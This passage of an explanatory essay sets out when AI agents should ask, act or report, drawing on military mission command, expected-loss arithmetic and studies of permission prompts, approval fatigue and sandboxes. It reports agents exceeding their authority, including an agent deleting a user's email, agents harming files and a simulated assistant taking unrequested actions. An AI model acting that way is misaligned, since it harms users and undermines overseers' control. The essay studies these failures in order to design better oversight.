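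In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues similarly distinguish what the user wants from what the model predicts. Their method uses the details a tool requires and the possible values of each. If a contacts list has two Jordans, for example, the agent has two possible recipients, however confident the model is about which one the user meant. This approach makes the agent less likely to overlook a candidate, at least when the tool can list them all.

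More reasoning alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on their ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort, using an ordinary prompt that let it either ask or answer. Above the "low" setting, it rarely asked for clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer rather than checking whether the model had understood the question.

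The model was small and its wrong answers harmed nobody, so the result may not apply to larger agents with tools. But it fits the finding that agents exceeded their authority about equally often at low and high reasoning effort. An agent doesn't find out that there are two Jordans by thinking longer about how to write the email.

### What each method assumes about the user

The methods also depend on the user in different ways:

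| Method | What somebody must supply | How the user behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | The value of each outcome and a cost per question | Answers closed questions much as the model predicts |
| REVOIR | The burden of questions and corrections | Answers, and in some versions corrects mistakes |
| Information-gain training | The user's true goal, during training | Reveals details only when a question is specific |
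| CIGAsk | Correct answers and labels for ambiguous queries, during training | Knows exactly what they meant and answers accurately |
| HiL-Bench training | A list of the gaps in each task, during training | Resolves any listed gap and rejects every other question |
| *Ask or Assume?* | A second agent | Is available throughout the task |

Methods that calculate at run time whether to ask can adapt to a new user or a more serious task if somebody changes the numbers in the calculation. Training methods don't need those numbers while the agent is working, but a developer who wants a different threshold may have to retrain the model. A developer could in principle combine the two, using training to produce good questions and a calculation to decide whether to ask them.

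None of the models that penalize questions accounts for how people tire of them. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the first question and the tenth, which they call a simplification. HiL-Bench training applies a fixed penalty of 0.1 to a bad question and none to a good one, however busy the user is.

The simulated users are imperfect substitutes for real people, even where researchers have checked them. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had human annotators judge whether answers met the user's need, the annotators disagreed with the simulated user in 17 of 89 cases, about one in five. REVOIR still performed reasonably well when the simulated user paid little attention, but it has not yet been tested with real people.

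## How could these lessons set an agent's ask threshold?

Most of what a subordinate must consider under military doctrine affects one of the quantities in the ask threshold, 1 − c/(G + L). The table shows this for the revocable link, starting from the earlier figures (p = 0.95, G = 10, L = 2 and c = 1), which give a threshold of 0.917.

| What changes | Effect | Ask threshold | What the agent should do |
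|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency: a reply would take four hours, and each hour loses 0.5 units | c rises to 3 | 0.75 | Act |
| Desynchronisation: colleagues will start work as soon as the recipient confirms, so a mistake does 10 units more harm | L rises to 12 | 0.955 | Ask |
| Clear intent: the manager says the contract is going out for signature | p rises to 0.99 | 0.917 | Act, with less risk |

A clear statement of intent doesn't change the threshold, but it can raise the agent's confidence enough to reach it. The threshold for the confidential email is 0.995, so an agent with a confidence of 0.99 should still ask.

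These lessons don't translate perfectly into an ask threshold. As the invoicing team example showed, desynchronisation sometimes calls for messaging a colleague rather than asking the manager. The formula also can't account for limits of law and authority, because no degree of confidence gives an agent permission to act.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The US Army's preference for action when in doubt suits a trained officer who faces an enemy and may have lost contact with superiors. The US Air Force also expects future adversaries to disrupt its communications, and argues that keeping control is then often riskier than delegating it. Its historical model is General George Kenney, who commanded air forces in the Southwest Pacific during the Second World War. Kenney chose commanders he trusted. Because distances were great and communications poor, he gave his task forces general guidance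 and let them plan their own operations.

An agent in an office can usually reach its manager in seconds, and nobody is exploiting the delay. The main reason to act without asking is that questions are a nuisance, which is much weaker than the risk of missing an opportunity. Avoiding a nuisance justifies guessing about the link, but not about the email.

An agent's competence is also more uneven than an officer's. Nichols (2026) notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the model Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. So a manager who has watched an agent draft a difficult contract well can't assume that it will notice a second Jordan.

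Armies promise to support officers who make honest mistakes, partly because officers who fear for their careers hesitate. An agent, as Nichols puts it, "has no career to end", so neither that promise nor the threat of punishment would affect it. Its caution has to come from its training, its instructions and the limits of its software.

Copies of an agent can also share a mistake. Suppose 1,000 managers each give a copy of the same model similar instructions about a contract, and each copy has a 95 per cent chance of reading them correctly. If the mistakes are independent, about 50 contracts will be misdirected. If either all the copies make the same mistake or none do, there is a 95 per cent chance that no contracts are misdirected and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 are. The average is still 50, but 1,000 misdirected contracts in one morning could overwhelm the people who have to deal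 with them.

A question can also be more valuable when the agent will face the same choice again. Sharing one link on a guess loses 0.6 units on average, less than the 1 unit lost by asking. But if the agent would make the same guess twice and can remember the answer, it should ask, because one question loses 1 unit and prevents an average loss of 1.2.

When agents delegate to other agents, a misreading can also pass down the chain. If each of three handovers independently has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the manager's intent, the last agent has it right only 86 per cent of the time. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They want agents to leave this zone and query a request that breaks no rule but is sufficiently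 ambiguous. The ask threshold is one way to decide how ambiguous a request must be.

### Proposals to command agents by intent

Military researchers were interested in giving machines a commander's intent before today's language-model agents existed. Army Research Laboratory (2017) examined what robots would need to know beyond that intent. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, treated intent as a way to coordinate people and software.

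More recently, Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer, suggested in an article for the Modern War Institute that operators load a drone's key tasks and end state before launch, in case it loses contact with them. In his reconnaissance example, a drone whose radio link fails visits a list of areas, looks for the listed equipment, then flies back towards the place where it lost contact to report. A person then decides what to do next. But key tasks are the part of an intent most like a plan. If the equipment has moved to an unlisted area, the drone hasn't been given a purpose it could use to work out a better place to look.

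Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and propose replacing "meaningful human control", in which a person directly oversees a machine and can intervene, with a relationship in which the machine acts independently within a commander's intent. Drawing on earlier work, they rate how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. They say mutual trust doesn't apply, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't return it. Intent and disciplined initiative apply in part, depending on the context. They consider risk acceptance well suited to machines because machines can quantify risk and choose accordingly. That seems too generous to current AI agents. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped their authority about as often when doing so would cause direct harm as when it wouldn't.

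Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, runs dozens of agents at home to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do, and they keep working within his intent when he is unreachable. He wants the armed forces to test the approach in ten-person units, using orders that set criteria for aborting and thresholds for referring decisions upward. His experience suggests that agents can work from a statement of intent, at least when L is small. He acknowledges that he loses only his own money when the project fails, and that nobody audits it.

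*AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026), an Australian Army paper, is more sceptical. It argues that ordinary language can never be entirely unambiguous, and that people trust each other's words partly because liars face punishment and shame, while machines face neither. The paper recommends using agents for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, but not for tasks that require much trust or autonomous decision-making. This is a sensible default for an army, but in an office it would rule out useful work that an agent could do safely by asking one question at the right moment.

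### What to settle before the work starts

These proposals, the military experiments and the theory together suggest a procedure. It begins with a statement of intent. For the contract, the manager might write:

- **Purpose:** get the client's signature before Friday's board meeting.
- **End state:** a signed copy is in the contracts folder.
- **Limits:** send only the version the lawyers approved, and agree to no changes.
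- **Outcomes to avoid:** nobody outside the client's legal team sees the prices, even if that means missing Friday.

The purpose makes it much less likely that the manager means the Jordan in finance. The last line covers a situation the manager hasn't foreseen. For example, if the client's Jordan is on holiday and an automatic reply lists a sales colleague to contact instead, the agent should wait. American commanders tended to omit both the higher purpose and the outcomes to avoid, so a form with a space for each would probably help.

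The Product Compass, a publication for product managers, has a similar template for agents. It includes measures that must not get worse while the agent pursues its goal, decisions the agent may make alone, and rules for when to stop. It also separates constraints written in the instructions from constraints enforced by software. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email probably lost her instruction to wait, but a software block on deletion would still have applied.

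Before a long task, the agent should then give a backbrief. Freestone recommends this for language-model systems, and expects users who answer clarifying questions to learn to write more precise instructions. A backbrief delays the start, and even a good one doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what it described. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* supports giving it before work begins, because it found that information about the goal of a tool-using task lost most of its value soon after the start.

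The backbrief should cover at least one way the plan could fail, because Shattuck's officers all briefed their plans and still often misread what their commanders wanted once the plans broke down. An agent could write, "I'll send version 3 to Jordan at the client firm. If Jordan is away, I'll wait." This gives the manager two chances to spot a misunderstanding. Some agents already ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

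A long task may also need checks along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, the participants typically read the record from the beginning to find the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the work that followed. The researchers used this pattern to build a model for timing confirmation requests to minimise the total expected time.

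As a simplified example, suppose a task has 30 one-minute steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, and each check takes the user a minute. After an error, the agent has to redo everything from the faulty step onward, and gets it right the second time. Checking only at the end adds about 8.7 minutes of checking and repeated work. Checking every ten steps adds 6.1 minutes, and checking every step adds 30.6.

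In a test with 48 people, the researchers' method reduced completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The participants' only task was to supervise the agent, so the benefit might be smaller for someone who has to interrupt other work for each check.

### Report and proceed with the two Jordans

Suppose reading a notice that names the agent's chosen Jordan burdens the manager by 0.2 units, and the manager catches 80 per cent of wrong guesses in time to prevent any harm. (In the earlier illustration, the manager caught 90 per cent.) The table compares each option with sending the contract to the right Jordan without troubling anyone.

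| Option | How to calculate the expected loss | Link (G + L = 12) | Email (G + L = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act silently | 0.05 × (G + L) | 0.6 | 10 |
| Ask | c | 1 | 1 |
| Report and proceed | 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (G + L) | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Reporting is the best option for the link. For the email, it is far better than acting silently but worse than asking, because the manager misses one wrong guess in five. Reporting would be better than asking only if the manager caught more than 92 per cent of wrong guesses.

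People may well catch fewer than 80 per cent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked only 60 per cent of those seven. They may have welcomed some of the ones they allowed, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 per cent.

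A notice that needs no reply is also easier to miss than a prompt that stops the work. But a manager who knows which Jordan should get the contract can spot a mistake more easily. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, the expected loss from reporting is 4.2 for the email and 0.44 for the link, where reporting is still the best of the three options.

The wording of the approval prompt matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that people approved 55 per cent of harmful requests when they saw a short conventional prompt, but 24 per cent when the prompt restated the limits the user had set and described the consequence of the action. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the more detailed prompt and 16 with the short one.

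If these results carried over to the two Jordans, a short notice would catch 45 per cent of wrong guesses and a full one 76 per cent. Suppose the short notice itself adds 0.2 units to the expected loss and the full one adds 0.4. For the link, the expected loss is then almost the same with either notice, at 0.53 for the short one and 0.54 for the full one. For the email, the full notice halves the expected loss, from 5.7 to 2.8. So an agent should keep routine notices short and save the detailed ones for serious actions.

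### A default for each kind of action

The values in this arithmetic are invented, as they were in the experiments by Dong and colleagues, but rough ones are enough to choose a sensible default. With p at 0.95, an 80 per cent catch rate and the same costs as before, the best option depends on G + L, the difference between a right and a wrong outcome:

- below 5 units, act silently;
- between 5 and 80, report and proceed;
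- above 80, ask.

The upper boundary depends on how attentive the manager is, and drops from 80 to 40 if the manager catches only 60 per cent of mistakes. Actions between 40 and 80 need more thought, but most actions will probably fall clearly on one side of that range.

A company could use this to sort an agent's actions into a few classes:

| Kind of action | Example | Default | If nobody answers |
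|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Read the email thread | Act | Not applicable |
| Easy to undo, within the agent's authority | Share a revocable link | Report and proceed | Continue |
| Hard to undo, modest harm | Email an ordinary meeting agenda | Report, wait a stated time, then send | Continue after that time |
| Hard to undo, serious harm | Email the confidential contract | Ask, however confident the agent is | Wait |
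| Outside the agent's authority | Send a contract the lawyers haven't approved | Prepare it and refer it to whoever can approve it | Wait |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar scheme, which blocks an action, allows it or sends it to a person, depending on how reversible it is and how much damage it could do. Authority needs separate treatment, because an agent might be able to move a colleague's files harmlessly and reversibly without having any right to touch them.

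The last column shows when an agent should treat silence as consent. The US Army's rule treats it that way, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't respond to a request for approval. The army's rule makes sense for the link, since waiting overnight loses more than a wrong guess would on average. For the email, the agent should pause, because a manager who hasn't replied may be asleep and unable to catch a mistake.

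Setting defaults by class of action worked badly in Yan's experiment. A second group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They blocked only 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60 per cent in the group that reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went through ran automatically.

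Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result still points to a limit of relying on classes of action. "Spending money" covered both an airport ride that the task required and a lounge pass that it didn't. An agent can use the class to judge how much harm a mistake could do, but it needs the statement of intent to judge whether a particular action serves the user's purpose. When it asks, its question should mention the relevant part of that statement: "You asked me to book the ride. Do you also want a $25 lounge pass?"

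### What a record of past readings can prove

A developer could use an agent's record instead of its stated confidence. Suppose the agent has correctly interpreted 190 of 200 similar instructions. That is 95 per cent, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from about 91 to 97 per cent.

This is precise enough for some decisions. With an 80 per cent catch rate, reporting on the link is better than asking whenever p is above two-thirds, so the agent can safely report on it. The agent should ask about the email, because the whole range is below 0.995.

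Showing that the agent may stop asking about the email is much harder. The agent would need about 600 readings with no errors, or about 950 with one, to support a success rate of at least 99.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Even an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 55 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 600 readings. At ten confidential emails a week, the test would take more than a year, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

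The readings also have to be informative, and 200 copies facing the same puzzle provide much less evidence than 200 different instructions. Unnoticed mistakes make the record look too good. If managers catch 80 per cent of wrong guesses, there were probably 12 or 13 mistakes for every ten recorded.

For grave actions, a fixed rule to ask is therefore better than a threshold that the agent applies to its own confidence. Suppose a company doesn't know whether its agent reads such emails correctly 95 or 99.9 per cent of the time. Always asking wastes 0.8 units per email if the agent's accuracy is 99.9 per cent, but saves 9 units if it is 95 per cent. The rule is worthwhile as long as there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that the accuracy is 95 per cent.

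Asking also produces evidence that might one day justify relaxing the rule. The agent can record its guess before each question and compare it with the answer. The question should be open-ended, because a manager who sees the guess may simply confirm it. This resembles the US Army's advice to let subordinates try their own solutions in training, when the consequences are low, so that commanders learn what their subordinates can do.

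The company should also review a sample of the actions the agent took without asking, including the successful ones. A reviewer who looks only at complaints will miss cases where the agent overlooked the second Jordan and happened to choose the right Jordan.

### When users stop reading

Users who get too many questions may stop considering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent do everything without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files. These are reports of harm, so they don't show how often approval works, but they show two common ways it fails.

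This fatigue makes a needless question more harmful than it looks. Suppose an agent asks about two confidential emails a day, and the manager always answers correctly. A developer then makes it ask about 20 links as well. The manager starts replying by reflex and now answers correctly about the emails only 97 per cent of the time. That adds an average loss of 6 units per email, or 12 a day. Spread over the 20 extra questions, this is 0.6 units each, which raises the loss per question from 1 unit to 1.6. If the manager supervises five agents, the total number of questions can be too high even when each agent asks a reasonable number, so the agents need to share one limit.

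Fatigue can also make an agent's record of approvals misleading. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust. An agent that treated 50 quick approvals as evidence that it had read its manager's intent correctly 50 times would become more confident as its manager stopped checking.

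*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between many permission prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over. Where possible, a better remedy is a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent's mistakes can affect. This lowers L, so the agent needs to ask about fewer actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. However, a sandbox can't limit the effects of actions that have to reach the outside world, such as emailing a client.

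Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the excessive actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. An agent that asks less often still has to explain what is at stake when it does ask.

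### Who answers for a mistake

In the US Army, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority. An agent can't answer to anyone in that sense. Nichols concludes that the commander who fielded the agent bears the subordinate's share of the burden. Freestone suggests training users to accept responsibility for misunderstandings so that they check an agent's output before acting on it.

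Fear of blame could make the agent's threshold worse. The US Air Force warns of commanders who withhold authority because they fear blame. A manager might similarly set every action to "ask", and would soon be too tired to read the questions. A developer might do the same so that any mistake appears to come from the user's click rather than the agent's design.

A logged approval is weak evidence that the approver understood the decision. Participants in all of Yan's groups reported a lot of control, even the group that blocked the fewest excessive actions. The agent also influences the decision by choosing what to look up and what to mention. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes this point about commanders, whose reasoning depends on the sources an agent selects.

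A fairer arrangement would hold people responsible for what they could control. Whoever sets the defaults would be responsible for them, and a manager who approves an action would be responsible only for what the question made clear. If the agent asked "Send the contract to Jordan?" without mentioning that there were two Jordans, most of the blame would belong to whoever designed the question.
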